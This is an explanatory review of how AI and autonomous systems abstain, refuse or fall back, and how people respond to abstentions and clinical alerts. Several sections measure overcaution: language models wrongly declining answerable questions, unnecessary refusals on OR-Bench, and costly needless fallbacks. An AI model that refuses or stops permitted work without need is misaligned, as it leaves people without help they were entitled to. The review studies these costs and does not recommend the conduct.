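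Some evidence suggests that models already carry information about whether a question is answerable and fail to use it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Just before a model writes its first word, they calculate a margin:

margin = highest logit for a word that starts an answer − highest logit for a word that starts a refusal

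A margin of zero or more means the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign correctly predicted whether the model would answer or decline in 97.6% of cases. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, yet it was still zero or more for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

To find out why, the researchers identified which parts of each network could be switched off without affecting the decision. A median of 5.2% of the parts mattered. The parts that made answering more likely tended to act in the early layers, while those that made declining more likely acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

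They then trained a small classifier on the activity of these parts to decide whether the model should answer. Its decisions were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those based on the sign of the margin, and it wrongly declined answerable questions 2.5 times less often. This is unusual, since most methods that abstain more also refuse more answerable questions. The comparison favours the classifier, because it learned from labelled questions while the margin had a fixed cut-off of zero. Moving that cut-off might achieve some of the same gain.

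The sample is large enough to take the improvement seriously, and it also appeared in models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. It is less clear that the models detect that a question is unanswerable. The lowest AUROC, 0.64, came from a dataset whose unanswerable questions were written to resemble answerable ones, so part of the signal on the other datasets may again come from the wording.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

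Each of these scores needs a threshold, which a designer can set using held-out questions with known answers. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, do this and correct for testing several thresholds on the same questions. They fix a list of K thresholds in advance and calculate an upper limit on each one's true error rate at confidence 1 − δ/K instead of 1 − δ. They then use the threshold that accepts the most answers among those whose upper limit is at most the target, α. This keeps the true error rate among accepted answers within α with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the target cannot be met.

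Suppose there are ten thresholds, δ is 0.05, and one threshold accepts 500 answers, 10 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but the exact upper limit at 99.5% confidence is about 4.2%. The paper also offers a quicker formula, but it gives a limit of 9.3%, so the system would need many more questions to certify the same threshold with it. The algorithm printed in the paper doesn't divide δ by K, the number of thresholds, and the proof doesn't cover that version.

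Dong and Shinnou report that the method kept errors within the limit across seven language models. As with conformal prediction, the guarantee requires future questions to resemble the ones used for calibration. It limits only errors, so the number of refusals depends on how good the score is. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* concludes that certified screening for false premises requires many refusals when the signal has an AUROC of about 0.7. For a rough calculation at that AUROC, suppose a quarter of the questions have a false premise, as in the Reddit data, and the designer wants to keep that share to at most 5% among answered questions. If the scores for both kinds of question follow normal distributions with the same spread, the system has to decline about 97% of all questions, including 96% of the sound ones.

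A designer who cares more about refusals can apply the guarantee to them instead. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, monitor a model's written reasoning for 102 phrases that suggest missing information, such as "impossible to determine". Every 250 tokens (pieces of words), the system divides the number of these phrases by the length of the reasoning so far and stops the model if the result exceeds a limit. They set the limit as in conformal prediction, using the highest value reached on each question in a set of answerable ones. With a target of 5%, the system will stop the model on at most 5% of answerable questions, if new ones resemble those in the set.

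Designers can set this method's limit without unanswerable questions, which is an advantage because they can't foresee all the ways a question can go wrong. But the method doesn't guarantee how many unanswerable questions it will catch. It also depends on the model expressing doubt, which won't happen if the model accepts a question's false premise.

### Scoring how typical a prompt is

The closest equivalent of an image detector compares each prompt with a collection of ordinary ones. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, use this to screen out harmful prompts without training on any examples of them:

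1. Collect about 40,000 harmless prompts.
2. Use three embedding models to turn each prompt into three lists of numbers, which are similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. For a new prompt, take four measurements with each embedding model of how closely it fits in with its nearest neighbours in the collection.
4. Combine the 12 measurements into one score, and flag the prompt if harmless prompts rarely get such a score.

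When its threshold was set to catch 95% of the offensive texts in OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, the detector wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts. The best existing method in the comparison wrongly flagged 75.2%. On OR-Bench, which tests for unnecessary refusals, the detector made 75% fewer of them than traditional methods.

The first result probably overstates how well the detector recognises offensive text. The offensive examples are Twitter posts and the harmless ones are instructions written for an assistant, so the detector could separate them by style alone. The reduction in refusals on OR-Bench is more convincing, because that benchmark uses harmless prompts that look suspicious.

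For a dosing assistant, the useful version would have a collection of the hospital's own dosing questions, so it could flag a question about tax. It would be much less useful for detecting missing context. A question that gives a creatinine level and a drug but no age would probably look typical, because it differs from a complete question by only a few words.

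## Falling back safely: experiments with robots, vehicles and learning agents

Designers of drones and self-driving cars have to plan the fallback as carefully as the check that triggers it, because withholding one action always means taking another. A drone keeps moving even when its software can't determine the next action, and stopping a car has its own risks, for example in a motorway lane. By contrast, a dosing assistant that declines to answer leaves the patient as he was, at least for the moment.

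### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have had a standard design for this problem since about 1997, going by the date in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). The *Simplex architecture* has three parts:

1. The *advanced controller* performs well but is too complex for engineers to prove safe, like a neural network that steers a drone. It proposes an action in every control cycle.
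2. The *baseline controller* is simple, and engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe, possibly at the cost of performance.
3. The *decision module* checks each proposed action against the state of the system. It either lets the action through or gives control to the baseline controller, and it can switch back once the system has recovered.

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the baseline controller only has to maintain or recover safety, not do the advanced controller's job, so a delivery drone's baseline controller might do nothing except land.

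The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes *admissible* states, which currently satisfy every safety limit, from *recoverable* states, from which the baseline controller can keep the system within those limits. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one.

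Suppose a cart is heading for a wall at 10 metres per second (m/s), and its baseline controller brakes at 5 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

v² ÷ (2 × a) = 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres

The decision module has to switch when about 11.4 metres remain, rather than 10, because it checks only every 0.1 seconds. If the advanced controller accelerates at 2 m/s² until the next check, the cart will move 1.01 metres and then need 10.4 metres to stop.

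On a wet floor, the brakes might manage only 2.5 m/s², and the cart would need 20 metres to stop. If the module switched at 11.4 metres, the cart would hit the wall at about 6.6 m/s. The safety proof would still hold, but only for a dry floor. A baseline controller can also meet unfamiliar conditions, and its proof covers only the conditions that the engineers assumed.

The guarantee also depends on the computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the decision module and the baseline controller must both run correctly in every cycle. An operating system fault that crashes either one removes the protection.

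Engineers disagree about how much they need to prove in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that mainly verifies the backup and the switching logic, and another that assumes nothing about the backup. A backup that performs a fixed manoeuvre is comparatively easy to analyse. One example is Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground by rolling them and pulling up. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) take the second approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replacing advance proof of the backup with checks during operation. They prove that the system is safe even when both controllers are black boxes. Their case studies include collision avoidance among F-16 aircraft with neural networks that sometimes give unsafe commands.

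### Leaving the operational design domain

An automated car has to fall back when it reaches the edge of its operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers claim it is safe. *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists two other triggers, faults and unexpected events. In each case the car performs a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which should end in a *minimal risk condition*, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder.

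Stopping may be called a "minimal risk manoeuvre", but *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) warns that it does not necessarily reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A car that brakes without taking account of its surroundings is not minimising risk, even if it happens to stop somewhere safe.

The best place to stop depends on the road. According to *Automated vehicles*, the hard shoulder is usually the safest place on a motorway, and stopping in a traffic lane is usually unsafe because the other traffic is so much faster. Stopping in a lane is less dangerous on slower roads, where other drivers are also more used to seeing stopped cars.

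Suppose a car loses a sensor on a motorway. In this invented example, the chance of a crash is 1 in 1,000 if it stops in its lane, 1 in 5,000 if it drives slowly to the next exit, and 1 in 20,000 if it pulls onto the hard shoulder. The car should use the shoulder if there is one. If there isn't, it should drive to the exit, even though it is outside its operational design domain, because stopping in its lane would be five times as dangerous. In terms of Chow's rule, the penalty for abstaining changes from one stretch of road to the next.

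### A drone that keeps its options open

A decision module that checks only position and speed would let a drone land on a burning roof, because the landing itself is within the drone's abilities. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, designed a system called AESOP for hazards of this kind. It combines a fast check for unfamiliar scenes with a slower language model that decides whether they matter:

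1. Before the flight, an embedding model turns descriptions of ordinary scenes into lists of numbers.
2. During the flight, the system compares the current scene with the most similar stored ones. It raises an alarm if the scene is more unusual than 95% of the ordinary ones.
3. After an alarm, the drone follows a path from which it can still reach each of its fallback sites, and it usually slows down to do so.
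4. Meanwhile, the language model decides whether to continue or which fallback site to use.

The third step gives the fourth time to run. At every moment, the planner calculates a path to each fallback site and requires all of these paths to begin with the same stretch, so the drone can fly that stretch before choosing a site. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone can still reach the chosen site if the answer arrives within a fixed time and the drone moves as its model predicts.

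The researchers tested AESOP in 500 simulated deliveries. A planner that looked for a way out only after recognising the danger reached the fallback site chosen by the language model in 15% of cases. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the language model's delay did so in 23%, and AESOP did so in 100%. These results are strong evidence that a designer must allow for the delay, but they don't show that the language model chose well. In a separate test on written descriptions of scenes, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning failed to call for a fallback in 11% of dangerous cases and called for one in 10% of harmless cases.

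The simulation assumed that the language model would answer within 1.5 seconds. When Sinha and colleagues timed language models from the drone's computer, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning took 18.9. The simulated drone averaged 2.5 m/s, so it would travel about 4 metres in 1.5 seconds and 47 metres in 18.9. Current models may answer faster, but a remote model's response time still depends on the network. Sinha and colleagues leave open what the drone should do if the time runs out, which is a serious gap in a fallback system.

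They also flew a real drone, which landed normally amid familiar clutter and diverted when another drone occupied its landing spot. When both landing spots were occupied, it hovered in a holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the fast alarm, and the language model correctly returned an instruction to land anyway. These flights show that the parts work together on real hardware, but they are too few to estimate an error rate.

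False alarms depended heavily on which scenes the system had stored. In simulated driving, a detector based on camera images caught 86% of anomalies and flagged 5% of ordinary scenes. When its stored scenes came only from other routes, it caught 99% of anomalies but also flagged 57% of ordinary scenes, because the scenery was unfamiliar. A detector that compared lists of objects caught 95% of anomalies with 5% false alarms, but the researchers gave it perfectly accurate lists.

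AESOP chooses among fallbacks that designers defined beforehand. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) presents FORTRESS, which identifies possible fallback goals during normal operation, including places nobody listed in advance, and plans a route to one when a monitor triggers an alarm. According to Hodge and colleagues, FORTRESS classifies a new fallback as safe if it is not close to a known failure. This test is weaker than a proof that the fallback works, because the list of known failures may be incomplete.

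### Failure detectors for robot arms

An unfamiliar situation is often harmless for a robot arm. Many newer arms use *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFE* (2025) reports that such models typically succeed at 30% to 60% of tasks they have never seen. A detector that stopped the arm on every new task would prevent those successes, so researchers now try to predict failure instead of detecting unfamiliarity.

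In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) present FIPER, a detector that combines two signs of trouble, a run of unfamiliar camera images and disagreement among the movements the robot's model proposes when sampled many times at the same moment. FIPER learns from 10 to 50 successful runs and needs no examples of failure. They tested it on five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair, and changed objects or starting positions to provoke failures.

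| When FIPER raises the alarm | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average time of alarm (share of the longest run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signs, stricter threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either sign, sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

A detector can easily score well on two of the three measures. The one in the last row catches every failure almost immediately, but only because it stops nearly every run. Results also varied by task. The average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs left alone was 96% for pushing the chair and 66% for sorting blocks.

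Römer and colleagues prove an upper limit on the rate of false alarms. At the settings they used, this limit was between 1% and 10%, but the observed rates were 16% and 35%. The limit applies only to successful runs in familiar conditions, but the tests included altered conditions. The proof also doesn't cover the sensitive threshold.

*SAFE* trains one detector on both successful and failed runs of many tasks. The detector reads the model's internal features, which fall in a similar region when the robot is failing, whatever the task. On simulated tasks that were new to the detector, it separated failed runs from successful ones with an average AUROC of 78 out of 100. The researchers also tested it on a real robot arm, with 60 runs of each of 13 tasks. The detector takes less than a millisecond per step, which leaves more time to respond than a monitor that has to consult a large language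 model does.

The detector loses some of that advantage when conditions change. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (*SAFECAST*, 2026) tested it on a real robot arm with new objects, clutter and different lighting. They also trained a version, and set its threshold, on runs they had deliberately altered by adding objects to the scene or rewording the instructions. The table shows F1 scores averaged over nine thresholds. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

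| Detector | Real arm, π0 model | Real arm, π0-FAST model |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |

With π0, both detectors scored below a rule that always predicts failure. The measure partly explains this. More than half of the runs failed, so a constant alarm is often right, and F1 doesn't count successful runs that are correctly left alone. The average also includes thresholds that no designer would choose. Even so, the result gives little reason to trust either detector with π0 in a changed environment. SAFECAST did better than SAFE in both columns, although Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that it may still do badly on changes unlike those it was trained on.

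### How much warning a detector gives

An alarm is useful only if it comes early enough for someone to act. Most datasets record whether a run failed but not when it began to go wrong, so a detector trained on them learns to treat the normal first half of a failed run as part of the failure. For *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) went through 500 simulated runs of each of three robot models frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly went off course.

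Their detector first learns from rough signs of trouble, such as movements that freeze, swing wildly or contradict the previous plan. It then learns from the marked times in a few runs it was least certain about. The table gives AUROC × 100 on tasks neither detector had seen, with SAFE first and FailureSpot second.

| Robot model | Is the robot failing at this moment? | Will the whole run fail? |
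|---|---|---|
| π0 | 76.6 → 90.5 | 67.7 → 81.8 |
| π0-FAST | 81.9 → 85.8 | 69.5 → 82.6 |
| OpenVLA | 64.7 → 63.0 | 54.5 → 50.3 |

FailureSpot clearly helped with two of the models, but on OpenVLA it predicted failed runs no better than guessing. OpenVLA plans only one movement at a time, so FailureSpot has no overlapping plans to compare. A designer who changes the robot's model has to retest the detector.

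At its most accurate threshold, FailureSpot's average alarm time was earlier than the average time at which the robot went off course. This is encouraging, but the averages don't show how many individual failures came with a warning, because a few very early alarms could offset many late ones.

These robot-arm studies evaluate alarms but do not test whether stopping or correcting the robot when an alarm is raised would have prevented the failure. Ma and colleagues leave intervention to future work. Intervening could also do harm, since their marking scheme allows for robots that go off course, recover and finish the task, and stopping such a robot would turn a success into a failure.

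### Asking a mentor for help

A system can also hand the decision to a more knowledgeable person or trusted program, which theorists call a *mentor*. They study how often an agent has to ask for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent for which some mistakes are irreparable. Such an agent can't safely use most learning methods with formal guarantees, because these methods assume that every mistake is recoverable and essentially try every behaviour.

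Let μ_t be the probability that the agent's action at step t avoids a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding one over T steps is the product

μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T

Small risks add up quickly because the probabilities of each step being safe are multiplied together. If every action is 99.9% safe, the chance of completing 1,000 steps safely is about 37%. If every action is 99.99% safe, it is about 90%.

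Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent that doesn't constantly ask the mentor for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. For example, if the right action in each new situation is unrelated to the right actions in earlier ones, the mentor's old answers don't help. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an agent could learn in a setting where catastrophes can't happen, an algorithm can ask less and less often and still do nearly as well as the mentor.

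A simple case shows why this is possible. Suppose the mentor always follows one of 100 rules, and the agent has the list but doesn't know which rule the mentor follows. The agent acts alone when all the remaining rules lead to the same action, and asks the mentor when they don't. Each answer eliminates at least one rule, so the agent asks at most 99 questions, however long it operates. Whenever it acts alone, it does what the mentor would have done. This guarantee no longer holds if the mentor's rule is missing from the list.

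*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a rule similar to the familiarity checks in image detectors. The agent acts alone if its situation is close to relevant earlier ones in which it asked a mentor for help, and otherwise asks again. It never observes the risk of its actions and learns only from the mentor's answers. Like those checks, the rule can miss a danger that its measure of closeness leaves out.

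An agent can also decide when to ask for help by assuming the worst. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies pessimistic agents that defer to a mentor. As an invented example, suppose an agent has three plausible models of the world, which give an action a 99%, 98% and 40% chance of being safe. Averaging them gives 79%, but a pessimistic agent uses 40%. It defers if it expects the mentor's choice to be 95% safe. Pessimism protects the agent only if at least one of its models predicts the danger.

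All of this work depends heavily on the mentor. Plaut and colleagues measure the agent against the mentor, so if each of the mentor's actions is 99.99% safe, an agent that matches the mentor still has a 10% chance of catastrophe over 1,000 steps. In the 2025 model, the mentor answers the agent's queries immediately, following a policy fixed in advance. A remote operator needs time to understand the scene, may be tired, and may have less information about it than the vehicle has.

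The mentor may also be busy. Suppose each of 1,000 vehicles asks for help once every ten hours, and each request takes two minutes. About three operators are busy on average, so a team of ten usually has spare capacity. But if 300 vehicles ask at the same moment, the last one waits about an hour. Something similar happened to Waymo's cars during a power cut. Such surges can happen even if the average rate of questions falls towards zero, because unfamiliar conditions often affect many vehicles at once.

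### When falling back is the worse choice

As with image detectors, false alarms can decide whether a fallback is worthwhile. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, and FIPER performs as it did at the sensitive threshold with both signs. Stopping the robot at every alarm would end about 9 of the 10 runs that would have failed and about 32 of the 90 that would have succeeded, so only about 22% of the alarms would be right. Even if every stop prevented the failure, stopping would be worthwhile only if a failure was more than about 4.5 times as harmful as a stop. If stopping prevented only half of those failures, a failure would have to be more than about 9 times as harmful.

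When a robot hands tools to a person, a failure could easily be much worse than a pause. But if a robot is stacking blocks, dropping one may be less of a problem than having someone come to restart the robot. A drone over a crowd may have no harmless option, and landing immediately could be worse than flying on with a possibly unreliable camera.

Before deployment, a designer who wants to rely on a fallback should be able to show:

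- From which states the fallback works, including the time needed to raise the alarm and choose a response. If the cart keeps moving at 10 m/s while it waits for an answer, 1.5 seconds adds 15 metres to its stopping distance and 18.9 seconds adds 189.
- In which conditions it works, and how old the evidence for that may be. A field that was empty when someone mapped it may be full of people today, so a fallback site needs a validity window too.
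- That the event which triggers the fallback won't also disable it. A drone that loses its network connection can't ask a remote mentor what to do about it.
- How often the alarm will sound in ordinary use, and how harmful the needless fallbacks will be, including when many machines fall back together.
- What the system does if nobody answers. The default has to be safe for as long as the wait might last, and a hovering drone will eventually run out of battery.

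## Studies of what people do with age labels, warnings and abstentions

When a dosing system abstains, a doctor still has to choose a dose, and coverage and selective risk don't measure how well the doctor chooses. Researchers often estimate this from records of decisions that people made without AI. That assumes people would decide the same way after being told that the AI had abstained, but experiments show that telling them can change their decisions.

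### How people decide after an abstention

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. An AI model decided whether each photograph contained an animal, but deferred to people on the roughly 1% where its score was inconclusive. The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each person 80 deferred photographs, chosen so that the model was right about half of them. Each person saw 20 photographs with each of four messages.

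| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| The AI deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages in the paper.)

People did best when they were told only that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suspect that this message made them concentrate harder, but did not measure how long people took. Showing people the predictions did harm because they and the model tended to struggle with the same photographs. When the model was right, most people already agreed with it, and seeing only its prediction raised their accuracy by just 5.1 points. When it was wrong, seeing the prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing.

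This is a good reason for a system that abstains to hide the answer it rejected, at least on similar tasks. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the result will hold for other data, uses or levels of expertise. Even with the best message, people got 38% of the deferred photographs wrong, so deferring a hard case to a person doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

The people who saw no message still knew they were working with an AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) instead compared abstention with no AI at all. They gave 259 US clinicians written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease, which are all treated differently. An AI model scored separately how likely each condition was.

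Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the researchers replaced every wrong prediction with the message "the model defers to you". They also withheld a few correct ones, to imitate an imperfect detector. The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
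|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| All predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance. Tiredness may also have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first.

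Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although everyone in that group had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. The predictions that remained on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the missing one. The effect was concentrated among clinicians who had never used such tools at work. The share of needed treatments they missed was 13 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 2 points higher for the others. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people.

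The same problem could arise in a hospital. If a screen recommends doses for two drugs and abstains on a third, a hurried doctor might leave out the third. A message such as "creatinine is three days old, repeat the test" might prevent this by giving a reason and a next step, but neither experiment tested such a message.

### Effects on later advice

An abstention can also change how people respond to the next recommendation. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. One group got AI advice on every decision, while the other got the message "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. Both groups then got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

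Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, those who had experienced abstentions switched 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those who had received constant advice. Among everyone else, the rate was 68.1% with abstentions and 73.4% with constant advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires confident users, who have to weigh every recommendation against their own opinion. They base this on a questionnaire that participants filled in after the last decision. But confident users may have been reacting to needless corrections rather than to the amount of advice. On two decisions, people in the constant-advice group got a recommendation for one good option even if they had already chosen another. Some people also switched from one good option to another, so switching did not always mean deciding better.

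A system can also give an answer and state its uncertainty. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased areas on MRI scans. When they could see the AI's uncertainty, their average trust score rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Higher trust and faster reviews are improvements only if the physicians still caught the AI's mistakes, which these two measures don't test.

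### How often clinicians override alerts, and why

Hospitals have used a simpler kind of warning for decades. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may show an alert about an allergy, another drug or weak kidneys. The doctor can usually *override* the alert and go ahead anyway. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts.

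Many overrides are correct. To judge them, pharmacists or doctors compared each one with guidelines and the patient's record. The reviewers within each study mostly agreed with each other, but the share of overrides they considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across studies. For alerts about kidney function, it ranged from 12% to 87.5%. (The review's abstract gives 27% as the lower figure, but its table includes a study with 12%.)

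Some of this variation comes from how researchers choose and judge the cases. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, reviewers judged 300 overridden warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys. Poly and colleagues list 29.4% of the overrides as appropriate, but 200 of the 300 warnings came from clinicians who overrode alerts especially often. Judgments also depend on the reasons doctors enter, most commonly "will monitor" and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Poly and colleagues note that nothing confirmed the doctors had monitored those patients.

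Doctors sometimes wrote that they overrode an alert because the medication list was out of date, the allergy record was inaccurate, or newer laboratory results were available. These reasons suggest that the alert relied on old data, so alerts should also show the age of their data. A doctor's reason can also be out of date. In one case, a doctor overrode an allergy alert for the antibiotic vancomycin because the patient had taken it before without a reaction, and this time the patient developed a rash.

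In an intensive-care study by Wong and colleagues, which Poly and colleagues summarise, there were 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 alert overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate, and 2.74 per 100 that they considered appropriate. For kidney alerts, the figures were 30.8 and 0. This suggests that the reviewers could tell dangerous overrides from safe ones, but it doesn't show how much harm the doctors would have prevented by following the alerts.

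Alerts with high override rates can still be useful, since even a 90% rate leaves one alert in ten that may change an order. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), finds moderately strong evidence that prescribing software with alerts reduces medication errors, and weaker evidence that it prevents injuries from drugs. It calls the net benefit difficult to estimate because researchers generally measured benefits and harms in different studies.

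### How false alarms weaken the response to true ones

According to *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, constant notifications can make clinicians less responsive to important warnings as well as minor ones, which is called *alert fatigue*. It can develop when most alerts are irrelevant. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, so a doctor who dismissed them all unread would have been right 93% of the time. The researchers deliberately chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts is probably higher across all drugs.

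Because of alert fatigue, a more sensitive detector can protect fewer people. In a hypothetical example, a detector catches 70 of 100 unfamiliar cases but raises so many false alarms that doctors act on only 10% of its alerts, true or false. It prevents 7 wrong recommendations. If a stricter threshold catches only 50 cases but doctors act on 40% of the alerts, it prevents 20. This assumes doctors pay more attention when false alarms are rarer.

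Some evidence supports that assumption. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about common painkillers that appear only for patients whose genes affect how their bodies process the drugs. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%, and the rate did not clearly rise between 2020 and 2024. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients whose records already listed such a painkiller, but only about 4% of the others. Clinicians therefore seem to have been judging each patient's case more than overriding alerts out of fatigue. The study is still weak evidence about false alarms, because these alerts differ from ordinary interaction alerts in more than their accuracy.

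Fatigue may set in even without false alarms. In the finance experiment, confident users who received constant advice accepted less of it as the session went on, although every recommended option was good. Hospital override rates don't show whether doctors are fatigued in this way or correctly judge that most alerts don't matter. To find out, researchers would have to randomly vary the share of false alarms and measure how doctors respond to the true ones.

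One way to reduce false alarms is to check which drugs the patient has already tolerated. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explores this for allergy alerts. Evidence of past tolerance can also go out of date, as the vancomycin case shows.

### Experiments on displays of data age

Most experiments on showing people the age of their data come from aviation. Pilots can receive weather radar images in the cockpit, but the images are several minutes old when they arrive. In a 2001 study by Yuchnovicz and colleagues, the delay was 7 to 14 minutes, and pilots had to subtract each image's timestamp from the current time to work out its age. Most did not do this consistently, and most misjudged how the delay affected their distance from the storm. Pilots generally said they knew about the delay at the start of the flight but soon began to treat the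 image as live. Two said they considered a delay of 7 to 14 minutes real time, compared with a pre-flight chart that could be hours old.

A clearer label might help with the subtraction. Researchers tested how accurately 21 participants judged the delay when it was shown as an age in minutes, a clock face or a standard UTC time. This can show which format is easiest to read, but not whether pilots with a better label keep further from storms. Pilots also have to work out where the storm has moved since the image was made. In another experiment, pilots had difficulty judging how close they would come to moving weather, whether it moved quickly or slowly. The researchers warned that training alone might not be enough.

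People can also read the label correctly and still misjudge the age of the data. *Weather Product Latency Versus Data Age* observes that users generally allow for the delay in receiving a weather product, but less often for the age of the measurements inside it. These measurements may be 15 to 20 minutes older than a cockpit display indicates, according to NTSB (2012), the US accident investigator.

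Comparable experiments on AI recommendations are hard to find, including in hospitals and military command, so it is unknown whether a doctor who sees "based on a blood test from Monday" would order a new test more often than one who sees no date. Large language models responded much better to a stated expiry time than to dates alone, but people may not. Labels could also do harm if doctors came to assume that unlabeled recommendations were current. An experiment could settle much of this by giving doctors the same recommendations with no label, a date, an age or an expiry notice, then counting the new tests they order and the wrong doses they give.

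### A date, a warning or a block

Designers can show the date and leave the rest to the reader, add a warning that the reader must dismiss, or block the recommendation until the reader gives a reason for using it. Hospital software has rough equivalents. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* describes passive alerts, which doctors can ignore; soft stops, which they can close without making a decision; and hard stops, which require a response before they can continue. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop more strictly, as an alert that either forbids the action or requires a third party to override it. A block that accepts a typed reason meets only the looser definition, so evidence about strict hard stops may overstate the effect of such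 a block.

| Design | What researchers observed | What this suggests for AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Passive date | Pilots knew about a delay and soon ignored it | A date alone is too weak when old data could cause serious harm |
| Warning to dismiss | Alerts can reduce errors, but doctors override about half to nearly all of them | A warning works best when it is rare and usually right |
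| Block that needs a reason | Doctors often gave reasons for overriding alerts that nobody checked, and a near hard stop delayed treatment | A block suits clear, serious mismatches and needs an emergency route |

None of these studies tested all three designs on the same recommendations, so the last column is inference. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reports positive results in every study of passive alerts it reviewed, but none of those studies were randomised. Only alerts that interrupt the user had support from randomised trials. The same review describes the near hard stop that caused clinically important delays to treatment. Frequency seems to matter for blocks too. According to TechTarget's report on the review by Powers and colleagues, clinicians in one study probably accepted hard stops because they were rare.

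For the nine-year-old boy, a block is reasonable. The adult formula has a stated age limit, so if the recorded age is correct, a block for anyone under 18 would almost never be a false alarm. The block could also direct the doctor straight to the paediatric pharmacist.

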